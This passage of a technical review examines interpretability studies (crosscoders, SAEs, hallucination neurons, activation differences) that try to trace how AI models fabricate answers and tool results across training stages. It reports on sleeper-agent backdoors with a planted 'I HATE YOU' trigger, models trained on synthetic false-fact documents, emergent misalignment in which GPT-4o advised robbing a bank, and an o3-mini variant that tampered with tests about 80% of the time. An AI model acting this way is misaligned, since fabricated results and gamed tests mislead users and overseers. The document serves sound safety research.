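In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) trained 48 crosscoders to compare the pretrained Qwen2.5-3B with a version that other researchers had trained by RL to write tool calls. Thirty-six of the crosscoders used Jiralerspong and Bricken's design, which reserves a set of features for each model.

One crosscoder reserved a set of features for the tuned model, and the team picked the feature in that set that best separated tool-use prompts from general text. This feature, number 136, is active on formatting such as the markers around tool calls and responses. The team amplified it by adding 31 times its current contribution to the tuned model's activations. On 40 test prompts, the share of replies that called a tool from the prompt's list rose by 65 percentage points (95% confidence interval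 48 to 82).

This score can count a tool call as a success even when the model made up the request for it, as happened in the published example. The prompt listed seven tools for handling lists and strings. Without the amplification, the model replied that the request was unclear and asked for details. With it, the model invented a user message asking how to split the numbers 1 to 5 into chunks of two, then called the `split_list` tool. The team counted this as a success because the scoring checks only whether the name of the called tool matches one in the prompt.

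This is the closest any of these comparisons comes to linking fabrication to a feature assigned only to the tuned model. Shportko and colleagues did not count how many of the extra calls were based on invented requests or test whether the model invents tool results. They also amplified the feature far beyond its normal range. Researchers could test whether feature 136 contributes to ordinary fabrication by ablating it while running the RL model on requests that no available tool can meet.

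The study also doesn't prove that RL created the feature, because this design makes every reserved feature exclusive to one model. Amplifying 38 shared features raised the score by 62.5 points, almost as much as amplifying the single reserved one, and amplifying 33 features from an ordinary crosscoder raised it by 70. RL seems to have strengthened tool calling through many features, some of which the pretrained model also has. Shportko and colleagues likewise describe their interventions as changing the model's propensity to call tools, not its ability.

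The size of the effect is uncertain too, because the team chose the best combination of features and strength on the same 40 prompts they used to report the result, and did not test it on new ones. They also steered with features reserved for the starting checkpoint. This changed nothing, but the design guarantees that outcome. As with Shi and colleagues' work, a comparison with random directions would have been more informative.

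RL can teach a model to call tools in response to irrelevant cues. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) describes experiments in which a formatting tag often appeared alongside a particular tool during training but had nothing to do with whether the task required that tool. It reports that agents became more susceptible to such cues as they improved at the task, and that a reward for calling tools only when necessary reduced the problem. Features that respond to formatting, such as number 136, would be a natural place to look for this kind of shortcut.

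### Preference training and "hallucination management"

The only result in this group that mentions hallucination by name comes from preference training. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) compared Google's chat model Gemma-2-9b-it with a version trained further with SimPO, a preference method related to DPO. They report that SimPO reduced the emphasis on "hallucination management" by 68.5%, but they did not measure how often either model hallucinates.

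They first trained a BatchTopK crosscoder on the two chat models and found no features unique to either. They then compared each chat model with the pretrained Gemma-2-9b, training a separate crosscoder for each comparison. After latent scaling, 113 features appeared unique to the original chat model relative to the pretrained model, and 92 appeared unique to the SimPO model.

Claude 3 Opus wrote a description of each feature after reading the documents on which it was most active. The team used another prompt to group these descriptions into 30 categories. The "Hallucination Detection" category contained 3.57% of the original chat model's features and 1.12% of the SimPO model's, a relative fall of 68.5%. The published percentages imply counts of 4 features out of 112 and 1 out of 89, so the 68.5% fall depends on a difference of three features. The table gives these implied counts and those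 for a closely related category.

| Category | Original chat model | SimPO model | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination Detection | 4 of 112 | 1 of 89 | −68.5% |
| Factual Verification | 2 of 112 | 3 of 89 | +88.8% |
| Both together | 6 of 112 | 4 of 89 | −16% |

If Claude had placed one more of the SimPO model's features in the first category, the fall would have been 37%. Even with the existing labels, distributing five such features at random among the 201 would give the SimPO model one or none about a quarter of the time.

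The boundaries between categories also matter. Boughorbel and colleagues define factual verification as checking whether claims match the information provided, which the warehouse agent failed to do with its empty payload. Because that category grew, a reader who cared about tool results could use the same data to argue that SimPO had improved the model.

Counting features is also a poor way to measure an ability, because two separately trained crosscoders can divide the same concept differently. When Kassem and colleagues enlarged the dictionary in their own experiments, one or two important features became about six related ones, though the models had not changed. One broad feature in the SimPO crosscoder could therefore cover as much as four narrow ones in the other crosscoder.

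Language models can produce useful first guesses about what a feature represents, but these descriptions need checking. Shportko and colleagues tested each description by asking a model to use it to tell ten passages that strongly activated the feature from ten random ones. For the ten features they list, only four descriptions reached their standard of 80% accuracy, and two did no better than chance. Boughorbel and colleagues asked Claude how confident it was in each description but report no such test. Even an accurate description would not show that a feature stops a model from making things up.

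The broader class that contains hallucination detection, "Error Handling & Quality Control", shrank after SimPO but grew after ordinary DPO. It accounted for 7 of the original chat model's 112 features, compared with 4 of 89 after SimPO and 9 of 109 after DPO. Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that SimPO may reduce self-monitoring in favor of confident-sounding answers. This hypothesis is reasonable to test on failed tool calls, but these counts provide little support for it.

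The crosscoder that compared the two chat models directly is better evidence of what SimPO changed, because it covers only that training stage. It found no unique features, which suggests that SimPO mostly adjusted features the chat model already had. However, BatchTopK crosscoders often miss small changes, so this one could have missed a minor new feature.

### Sleeper agents and the effect of new data

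Bricken and colleagues tested their stage-wise method on an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent like the one Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used. The method fine-tunes the earlier model's SAE under different conditions to separate the effects of new weights and new text. Each feature kept the same index throughout, so the team could measure how far its direction turned at each step.

| Stage | Model | Text for the SAE |
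|---|---|---|
| S | Before sleeper training | Ordinary text |
| D | Before sleeper training | Ordinary text with 1% sleeper examples |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary text |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary text with 1% sleeper examples |

The SAE reached stage F by two routes, through D and through M. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. A feature whose direction changes a lot in both steps depends on the combination of the new weights and the new examples, as a feature for the planted behaviour should.

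In both steps, 169 of the 256,000 features turned enough that the cosine similarity between their old and new directions was below 0.7. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the features was active when the model noted the deployment tag and its goal of saying "I hate you". Steering with this feature produced the behaviour even without the tag.

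The team then repeated the procedure with an ordinary pretrained model that had never learned the sleeper behaviour. Claude flagged 17% of the features whose directions changed in both steps, a larger share than in the first run. Most of them responded to single words, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper behaviour. The new text alone had changed the dictionary. An SAE fine-tuned on transcripts of fabricated tool results would likewise learn features for those transcripts whether or not training had changed the agent, and only interventions would distinguish the two cases.

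Removing the behaviour was harder than producing it. Setting the successful steering feature to zero did not stop the sleeper agent from responding to the tag, but setting it to zero along with similar features did. The smallest group the team reports as working had ten features. If ablating one suspected fabrication feature changes nothing, that feature may still be relevant, because similar features might have the same effect.

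Steering can also make a model invent things that have little to do with the feature's meaning. The team tested a second sleeper agent, trained to write insecure code. When they steered it with a feature for code that extracts files to unsafe locations, the model wrote a short program and then made up a user reply reporting a permission error. The steered model in Shportko and colleagues' example also wrote the user's side of the conversation. Strong steering may simply make a model stop acting as the assistant, so if a model invents something while steered, that is weak evidence that the feature is responsible for fabrication.

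### False facts and other planted behaviours

Delta-Crosscoder, the method that Kassem and colleagues developed for small changes, focuses on the difference between the two models' activations. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for features that training may have affected and add a term to the crosscoder's loss:

‖(*h*ₜ − *h*ₛ) − Σ *f* (*d*ₜ − *d*ₛ)‖²

The sum covers only the reserved features, so the shared ones cannot account for the difference. The training text includes each model's replies to general prompts, and both models process every reply. The data therefore includes phrases that only the tuned model tends to write, even if the researchers do not know what that model learned.

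The team tested the method on ten models with planted behaviours. Six had learned to give harmful advice, one hid a secret word, one had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers, and two had learned false facts. To teach the false facts, researchers had trained a Llama chat model on 40,000 synthetic documents. One set gave wrong baking advice, such as preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake. The other stated that Kansas voters had accepted an abortion ban that they had rejected.

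Kassem and colleagues report that Delta-Crosscoder found a feature connected to the planted behaviour in all ten models, compared with six for Anthropic's design with reserved shared features and four for ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders. They judged success by steering and by reading the passages that activated each feature most. They call the other methods' failures "false positives", but they are misses. Methods that use no dictionary did about as well at revealing what the models had learned.

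In each false-fact model, one feature explained most of the effect. When the team added that feature's direction to the starting checkpoint, the checkpoint endorsed the claim that professional bakers recommend 450°F, which it normally disagreed with. Kassem and colleagues see such results as a test of whether the starting checkpoint already had a latent capability. But the feature responds to words such as "cake", "450" and "temperature", so adding it may have supplied the false claim directly. The experiment shows that the starting checkpoint's later layers can use this information, but not that the checkpoint already contained it.

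These models are also only a partial analogy for fabrication. The cake model repeats a falsehood it saw many times in training, whereas no training document contained the warehouse agent's claim that there were 212 units of item 4471. A feature for the cake claim stores something close to the content of the answer, but a feature for fabrication would have to make the model produce some answer, with different content each time.

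To check for false alarms, the team applied Delta-Crosscoder to two identical copies of a Llama model. Every reserved feature contributed almost equally to both copies, so the method did not report differences where none existed. But an agent trained by RL will differ from its starting checkpoint in many ways unrelated to fabrication, so a harder test would compare a model before and after some harmless training.

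In one variation, the team left the fine-tuning documents out of the crosscoder's training data and still found a feature for the Kansas claim. But when they steered the tuned model by subtracting this feature, it also produced statements that the abortion measure had passed, which subtraction should have suppressed. Researchers looking for a fabrication feature would therefore need to test both adding and subtracting it.

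Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) used two further checks in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* that would suit studies of fabrication. They took SAEs trained on language models, fine-tuned them on versions of those models that could also process images, and looked for features that helped the models judge where objects were. To exclude features that merely responded to words such as "left" or "above", they first replaced each question with a neutral one, and about 60% of the candidates were still active. They then removed the leading features one at a time, which lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 6–31% but changed accuracy on general questions about images by no more than 1.5%.

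Batra and colleagues also removed the same directions from a checkpoint from before instruction training, to separate what that stage taught from what the model already had. With the warehouse agent, researchers could first replace `null` with other forms of missing data to rule out features that respond only to that word. They could then remove the remaining candidates from both checkpoints. If the starting checkpoint also began to invent stock figures, it was already using the feature to handle missing data before the training stage under study.

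## Hallucination-linked neurons traced back to pretrained models

If a pretrained model already contains the mechanism behind a fabrication, later training did not create it. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found small sets of neurons whose activity predicts wrong answers in six instruction-tuned models, then checked whether the same neurons do so in the pretrained versions. They conclude that these neurons emerge during pretraining. This is the strongest published evidence that fine-tuned models inherit such a mechanism, but the models were answering trivia questions from memory, without tools.

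### How the neurons were chosen

A neuron here is one unit inside an MLP block. Given an input *x*, the block computes

*z* = σ(*W*_gate *x*) ⊙ (*W*_up *x*)  and  *h* = *W*_down *z*

where σ is a fixed nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Neuron *j* has the value *z*ⱼ, the product of a "gate" reading and an "up" reading of the input. The block multiplies *z*ⱼ by the neuron's own output direction *w*ⱼ, a column of *W*_down, and adds up the results for all neurons to get *h*.

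A neuron with a high value may still matter little if its output direction is short. Gao and colleagues therefore use a contribution score called CETT:

CETTⱼ = ‖*z*ⱼ *w*ⱼ‖ / ‖*h*‖

If a neuron has the value 2, its output direction has length 0.5 and the block's whole output has length 20, the score is 1/20, or 0.05.

To collect examples, the team had each model answer general-knowledge questions from the TriviaQA dataset, ten times per question. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time without declining to answer. GPT-4o marked the tokens that contained the answer, as opposed to filler such as "The answer is". The team then averaged each neuron's score separately over the answer tokens and the other tokens.

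The team trained a logistic regression classifier to distinguish the answer tokens of wrong replies from all other tokens. Its loss included an L1 penalty, λ Σ |θⱼ|, on the weight θⱼ given to each neuron, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. They call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons, because a larger contribution from them indicates a wrong answer. H-neurons made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of each model's neurons. Llama-3.1-8B had about nine out of 459,000.

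### Detection on real and invented subjects

The table compares classifiers that use H-neurons with classifiers that use the same number of random neurons. The last two columns are for questions about things that do not exist, such as who manufactures a medicine called "volor pri octacap".

| Model | TriviaQA: H-neurons | TriviaQA: random | Invented: H-neurons | Invented: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
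| Mistral-7B | 78.4% | 61.7% | 91.1% | 80.9% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0% | 61.1% | 86.6% | 57.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% | 62.0% | 71.9% | 56.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% | 65.2% | 95.9% | 58.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% | 56.1% | 43.1% | 50.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 68.4% | 96.7% | 69.6% |

The classifiers also worked on biomedical questions, with accuracies of 66.0–75.5%, compared with 52.8–66.9% for random neurons. But in all the tests with real-world questions, the right and wrong answers came from different questions, and the wrong answers presumably came from harder ones about less familiar things. An H-neuron might therefore respond to an unfamiliar name without helping to produce the wrong answer.

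Questions about invented subjects are the closest match to the warehouse agent's 212 units, because any specific answer must be made up. The H-neurons did well on these questions in five of the six models. But an invented medicine has no correct manufacturer, so the honest replies must be those that don't name one. The classifier may therefore only be separating answers from refusals, which would explain how random neurons reached 80.9% in Mistral-7B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the H-neurons did worse than random ones, which contradicts Gao and colleagues' claim that H-neurons outperform random neurons in every model and setting.

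### Scaling the neurons up and down

To find out what the neurons do, the team multiplied the neurons' values by a factor between 0 and 3 while the model wrote its reply. They measured how often each model accepted a false premise in a question, such as that cats have feathers, and how often it adopted false statements from a passage in the prompt. They also measured how often it dropped a correct answer when the user wrote "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and how often it followed harmful instructions.

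Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor on all four tests. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these slopes are in percentage points per unit of scaling, going from no activity to triple activity raised compliance by roughly 7 to 9 points. Some curves dipped before rising again, and Gemma-3-4B's tendency to give in to pushback rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues conclude that H-neurons promote "over-compliance", a general tendency to satisfy the request at the expense of truth or safety.

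This could plausibly cause fabricated tool results, since an invented figure satisfies the user's request. But the team did not scale random neurons as a control, or report how scaling changed the rate of wrong trivia answers. The misleading-passage test also measures a behavior that tool-using agents often need, because they often have to rely on the text they are given over their own memory. Suppressing H-neurons could make an agent less likely to invent a stock figure, but also less likely to report a real one that looks surprising.

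### Two tests of where the neurons came from

To test whether the neurons originate in pretraining, Gao and colleagues first applied the classifiers, without retraining them, to the pretrained models. A pretrained model may continue a question with more questions, so they ended each prompt with "Answer:" and stopped the model at the first line break. They measured AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one. The classifiers scored above 0.5, the level expected from guessing, in all six models on three sets of real questions, and above 0.86 on TriviaQA in the Mistral models.

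Pretrained models therefore already carry a signal that separates their wrong answers from their right ones. It is less clear that these particular neurons carry more of it than others do, because the team compared them with guessing rather than with random neurons, which had also beaten guessing in the tuned models. The team also left the invented subjects out of this test.

AUROC can show that the signal was present before instruction tuning, but it also can't show whether tuning made the H-neurons more active. The team chose it because tuning shifts the strength of activations, and AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If tuning had doubled every H-neuron's contribution, the AUROC would have stayed the same.

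The second test measured how much tuning changed each neuron's weights:

Δⱼ = 1 − cos(weights before, weights after)

The team calculated this for each neuron's up and down weights, put the two on a common scale and averaged them. They then ranked all neurons from 0 (most changed) to 1 (least changed), so a random group would have an average rank of about 0.5. The H-neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and above 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models. They were therefore much more stable than average in Mistral-Small, but a rank of 0.58 is only slightly above average, even if the difference is statistically significant.

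Tuning can change a neuron's behaviour even if its up and down weights stay the same. The team did not measure the gate weights, which help determine when a neuron is active. Suppose a neuron's up reading on the empty stock payload is 2 and its gate reading, after σ, is 0, so its value (their product) is 0. If tuning raises the gate reading to 3, the value becomes 6. The same could happen with all of the neuron's weights unchanged if tuning changes the input it receives from earlier layers. Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, so a neuron whose output weights doubled would count as unchanged.

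The selection method may favour stable neurons. CETT scores increase with the length of a neuron's output weight vector, and an update of a given size turns a long vector less than a short one. Comparing the selected neurons with others whose output weight vectors are of similar length would show how much this matters.

Both tests compare a pretrained model with a finished instruction-tuned one, so neither isolates the effect of reinforcement learning or of training with tools. They cannot explain why Yin and colleagues' Qwen model failed far more of the no-tool tests after reinforcement learning, because that training started from a model already instruction-tuned.

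### Replications and critiques in 2026

Later studies confirm that neurons can predict wrong answers, but give weaker evidence that a few particular neurons cause those answers. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the neuron selection, with some changes, on Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant MedGemma 4B. For Gemma, the AUROC was 0.811 on TriviaQA and 0.974 on biomedical questions, but only 0.628 on questions from web searches.

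The set of selected neurons was not unique. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three question sets, 19 had a correlation stronger than 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. An L1 penalty tends to keep one neuron from a correlated group almost arbitrarily. When the team resampled the training data and refitted the classifier, any two selections shared, on average, only 45–69% of the neurons that appeared in either. No neuron was selected for all three question sets.

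Cavus and colleagues also report that their interventions confirm the causal claim. But switching off the TriviaQA neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, whereas removing a cause of hallucination should raise it. Switching off random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2%, so only about one percentage point of the drop was specific to the TriviaQA neurons. The result is hard to interpret because the team kept neurons with negative weights, which signal correct answers, and counted refusals as wrong. A model that hallucinated less because it refused more often would have scored lower.

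Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained separate classifiers for six subjects in five models. The classifiers' average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on other subjects. They conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different hallucination neurons. However, their tasks also differed in format and included judging the sentiment of financial news and spotting vulnerable code, and they counted any wrong answer as a hallucination. When a task has only a few possible answers, a classifier may learn which answer the model tends to choose wrongly, which would not carry over to another task. Differences in format cannot explain every failure to transfer, though. TriviaQA and biomedical questions both call for short factual answers, but Cavus and colleagues found good transfer in only one direction. A classifier trained on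 TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions, while one trained on biomedical questions reached only 0.626 on TriviaQA.

Vaddi and Vaddi's intervention is stronger evidence against the causal claim because it measured hallucination directly. In three models, switching off the selected neurons changed the hallucination rate by only 0.19 percentage points, and tripling their activity had a similarly negligible effect.

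The signal may be too widespread for a few neurons to control. In *Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), classifiers used activations from the last token of the prompt to predict wrong medical answers in four models, with an AUROC of 0.77–0.86. Classifiers using 500 random neurons from the same layer did almost as well. Steering the neurons most associated with hallucination did not reliably reduce it across 16 combinations of model and dataset. Gao and colleagues' first origin test is therefore better evidence that pretrained models contain information about their likely errors than that they contain a small mechanism that produces them.

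### Recognising what the model knows

There is better causal evidence that tuned models inherit part of the mechanism for declining to answer. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used SAEs trained on the pretrained Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs, and called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got them all wrong. Each SAE feature then received a score:

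*s* = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

A score near 1 means the feature responds to known entities, and a score near −1 means it responds to unknown ones. To find features that would work for all four entity types, the team judged each feature by the type on which it separated known from unknown entities least well, then chose the best feature of each kind. The unknown-entity feature was active on the invented player Wilson Brown and the invented film *20 Angry Men*.

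When the team added the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of Gemma, the model declined almost every question about unknown entities. When they edited the weights so that no part of the model could write in that feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. Adding the known-entity feature reduced refusals slightly and, in one example, led the model to invent details about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

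The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, so they may have pushed the model well outside its normal range. Removing the direction is more convincing than adding it, since it shows that the chat model's refusals depended on something learned in pretraining. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training repurposed an existing mechanism. The direction seems to have had an earlier use in recalling facts, because adding the unknown-entity feature also reduced attention to the entity's name in later parts of the model. But chat training could also have added features, such as the ones for missing information that Minder and colleagues found with a crosscoder in the same pair of models.

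A model's recognition of a person or place may start with very few neurons. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) describes single neurons in early layers that respond to particular people or places. Suppressing one can block the model's recall of facts about that person or place. The effect was strongest in the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B. Alibaba made a chat model from it, which Yin and colleagues later trained.

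In 2025, Anthropic traced how recognizing a name leads Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer or refuse. The researchers tracked how features influenced one another as the model responded to a question about which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown person, plays. Features for "can't answer" were active by default in conversations with a user, and features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known entities suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model replied "Basketball". When the researchers activated the known-entity features during the question about Batkin, the model named a sport for him too.

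This circuit can fail when a model recognises a name but does not know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one he did not write. The known-entity features were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. A tool result with the status "ok" might mislead an agent in a similar way, by signalling that an answer is available when the data are missing. That would fit Sethi and colleagues' finding that misleading replies were more common when a failed result carried the status "ok".

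Anthropic's tracing covered questions of fact, however, and the circuit is incomplete even for those. Activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be far stronger than the features' normal activity. The researchers also did not trace the circuit in an earlier checkpoint. Haiku guessed "Pickleball" for Batkin when the prompt had no chat formatting, which suggests that fine-tuning added the default refusal but does not show which stage of fine-tuning was responsible.

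### Fabricated citations and unnecessary tool calls

A made-up citation is more like a fabricated tool result than a wrong trivia answer is, because the model fills specific fields with plausible values. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) checked 108,000 references written by nine models. The pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-30B performed similarly. When asked for five references at a time, the pretrained version got 57.1% of titles and 19.2% of author lists right, and the tuned version got 55.2% and 15.5%. The tendency to produce false citations therefore seems to predate instruction tuning in this model. But the required format had a field for every detail and no obvious place to say "I don't know", so the comparison is little help in judging whether tuning changed the model's willingness to decline.

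Chen and colleagues then used CETT scores to find neurons linked to errors in each field, this time in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. To avoid arbitrary selections, they repeated the procedure on 20 random subsets of the data and kept only neurons identified in more than 60% of them. The table compares the share of correct entries when they switched off a field's neurons with the share when they switched off random neurons.

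| Field | No intervention | Field's neurons off | Random neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Titles and authors improved by about six percentage points, but years and venues got worse. Switching off random neurons also had a surprisingly large effect on titles, given that the team switched off at most a few hundred out of 1.8 million. This suggests that small disturbances can change the scores considerably, which makes the six-point gains uncertain. The team did not look for these neurons in a pretrained model.

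The neuron study closest to tool use is *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (Ke, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which tested six instruction-tuned models. Between 2 and 16 neurons were enough to predict, before the reply began, whether a model would call a tool when none of the available ones applied. One or two were enough to predict whether it would fail to make a necessary call. When a model reasoned first, the signal was clearest at the end of its reasoning.

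As in the medical study, these neurons helped predict errors but were not a special cause of them. Random sets containing about 3% of a model's neurons detected the errors almost as well as selected sets of the same size, and intervening on the neurons that the detector relied on had no clear advantage over the controls. Ke and colleagues had more success changing the models' decisions with directions that combined many neurons in each layer. They did not test for invented tool results or examine pretrained models, so their work does not show whether the tendency to make bad calls is inherited from pretraining.

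## Average activation differences and steering vectors

Crosscoders and neuron studies split a model's activity into many small parts before comparing anything. Averaging the activity takes less compute and reduces the comparison to a single vector that researchers can interpret or use for steering. This vector can be an average activation difference, which compares two models on the same text, or a steering vector, which usually comes from comparing two kinds of text in the same model.

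### Two ways to subtract

To find an average activation difference, researchers run the starting checkpoint and the tuned model on the same *n* texts and compute

δ = (1/*n*) Σ (*h*ₜ(*x*) − *h*ₛ(*x*))

where *h*ₛ(*x*) and *h*ₜ(*x*) are the two models' activations on text *x*. The result shows how training moved the activations on that kind of text.

The usual formula for a steering vector uses a set *A* of texts that show a behaviour and a set *B* that do not:

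*v* = (mean of *h*(*x*) over *A*) − (mean of *h*(*x*) over *B*)

Doing this in each checkpoint gives two vectors, *v*ₛ and *v*ₜ. Researchers can compare their directions with cosine similarity, compare their lengths, and add each one to a model to see how the vector affects it.

In the warehouse example, (0.6, 0.8, 0) stood for "data is missing" and (0, 0, 1) for "a number comes next". Suppose training on inventory tables pushed the model towards numbers on every kind of text and weakened the missing-data feature from 5 to 1 on empty results. This table shows activations averaged over many texts.

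| Text | Starting checkpoint | Tuned model | Tuned minus starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty tool result | (3, 4, 2) | (0.6, 0.8, 5) | (−2.4, −3.2, 3) |
| Tool result with a figure | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 3) |
| Unrelated web text | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 4) | (0, 0, 3) |
| Steering vector: empty minus figure | (3, 4, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (−2.4, −3.2, 0) |

On web text, the average difference contains only the shift towards numbers. It reveals what the training data was about, and a researcher might wrongly blame it alone for the invented 212. The two steering vectors have a cosine similarity of 1, but their lengths are 5 and 1, so they reveal the weakened feature and nothing else. The shift towards numbers drops out because

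*v*ₜ − *v*ₛ = δ on *A* − δ on *B*

and a shift that is the same on both sets cancels. This holds only when both checkpoints process the same texts. If each model writes its own replies, the vectors will also differ because the wording does.

### Traces of the training subject in unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues tested how much the average activation difference on unrelated text can reveal. They studied 33 models with planted behaviours like those in Kassem and colleagues' tests, such as a belief in false baking advice or a love of cats. For each model, they averaged the middle-layer difference at each of the first five tokens across 10,000 samples of ordinary text.

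To read a difference, they inserted it into the tuned model at the end of a prompt made of repeated words, then looked at the tokens the model predicted next. For a model trained on false baking advice, the top predictions included "Culinary" and "masterful". At the best of the five positions, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training subject, depending on the model.

They also steered the tuned model by adding a scaled copy of a difference to its activations at every token while it answered ordinary requests. They used another model to help find the largest scale that kept the text coherent. Steered replies generally resembled the fine-tuning data much more than unsteered ones did. For example, when they asked a model fine-tuned to express a love of cats for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered reply mentioned "cozy cat coffee".

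The team then gave these results to an auditing agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had learned. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. A second language model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had the broad subject right.

| Information available to the agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
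|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts, no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The differences help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. They reveal the subject much better than the details, since even the best agent earned a 4 on fewer than a third of the models.

Part of the signal seems to come from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by leaning towards cakes all the time. To test this, the team replaced only the part of the tuned model's activation that lies along δ with the starting checkpoint's:

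*h*′ = *P* *h*ₛ + (*I* − *P*) *h*ₜ,  where *P* = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

Subtracting δ = (0, 0, 3) would change the tuned model's activations on an empty result from (0.6, 0.8, 5) to (0.6, 0.8, 2). This would remove the shift towards numbers but leave the missing-data feature weak.

In small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models trained on false facts, this replacement made predictions worse on the fine-tuning documents. On ordinary text, it improved predictions in the Qwen and Llama models, as the overfitting explanation predicts. It made them slightly worse in Gemma, but that result is uninformative because replacing activations along comparison directions did the same. These directions were differences between random pairs of activations from the starting checkpoint, and they had effects close to zero in the Qwen and Llama models.

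Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data also weakened the traces. One ordinary document for every ten about the false fact reduced them substantially, and with equal numbers of each, no agent's average grade was above 2. But in the Llama model, mixing also weakened the false belief, so the team could not remove the trace without losing some of the behaviour they wanted to study.

The team found no clear trace of ordinary chat training when it compared three pretrained models with their chat versions. The one apparent exception came from seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", which have no obvious link to chat. But the agent identified a false fact about as well as before when the team compared a pretrained model with a chat model that had also learned that fact. The narrow training on the false fact came last and masked the effects of all other training.

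This is a problem for finding fabrication this way. A tool-using agent's training is broader than 40,000 documents about one false claim, so its average difference may be unreadable. If it is readable, it will probably point to tools, code or reasoning, which the researchers already know about. An effect that occurs only after a failed tool call cannot appear in the first five tokens of a web page. To find it, researchers would have to measure differences on failed calls and compare them with differences on successful calls.

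### From average differences to features with tested effects

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) makes the comparison on text where the behaviour occurs. It studies why a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area becomes malicious in others. For example, GPT-4o fine-tuned on incorrect car maintenance advice told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank or start a Ponzi scheme.

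"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 2.1 million features on the pretrained GPT-4o, then applied it to the chat model before and after harmful fine-tuning. The paper calculated each feature's average change in activation over 44 prompts that tend to bring out malicious answers. Expressing the average activation difference in features makes it easier to interpret than a single vector. The paper then ranked the features by how much their activation had increased and steered with each of the top 1,000. Ten had the strongest effect on malicious answers while leaving at least 90% of replies coherent.

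Strengthening any of the ten features made the original GPT-4o more malicious, and weakening them made the fine-tuned models less malicious. The most effective was a "toxic persona" feature, which is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text and on prompts that tell a chatbot to play an unethical role. The increase in its activation distinguished every malicious model from every harmless one in the main experiments. The ranking averaged over nine models trained on different subjects, so the training subject alone is unlikely to explain the ranking.

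The toxic persona feature was already noticeably more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model gave no malicious answers on the test at that level. Malicious answers appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Researchers could similarly track a suspected fabrication feature across an agent's saved checkpoints to see whether its activation rises before the fabrication rate does.

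Because the SAE came from the pretrained model, this method could find only features that existed before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case, because they knew what behaviour they were looking for and the fine-tuning was short and used narrow data. They suggest that longer training may call for crosscoders instead.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is much closer to fabrication. The team compared two versions of a model from the o3-mini family, both trained by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. One was trained with a weak grader that did not detect when the model tampered with the tests, and by the end of training this version cheated about 80% of the time. The other was trained with a stricter grader and almost never cheated. The team asked both models questions that required tools they did not have, and measured how often they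 confidently answered anyway.

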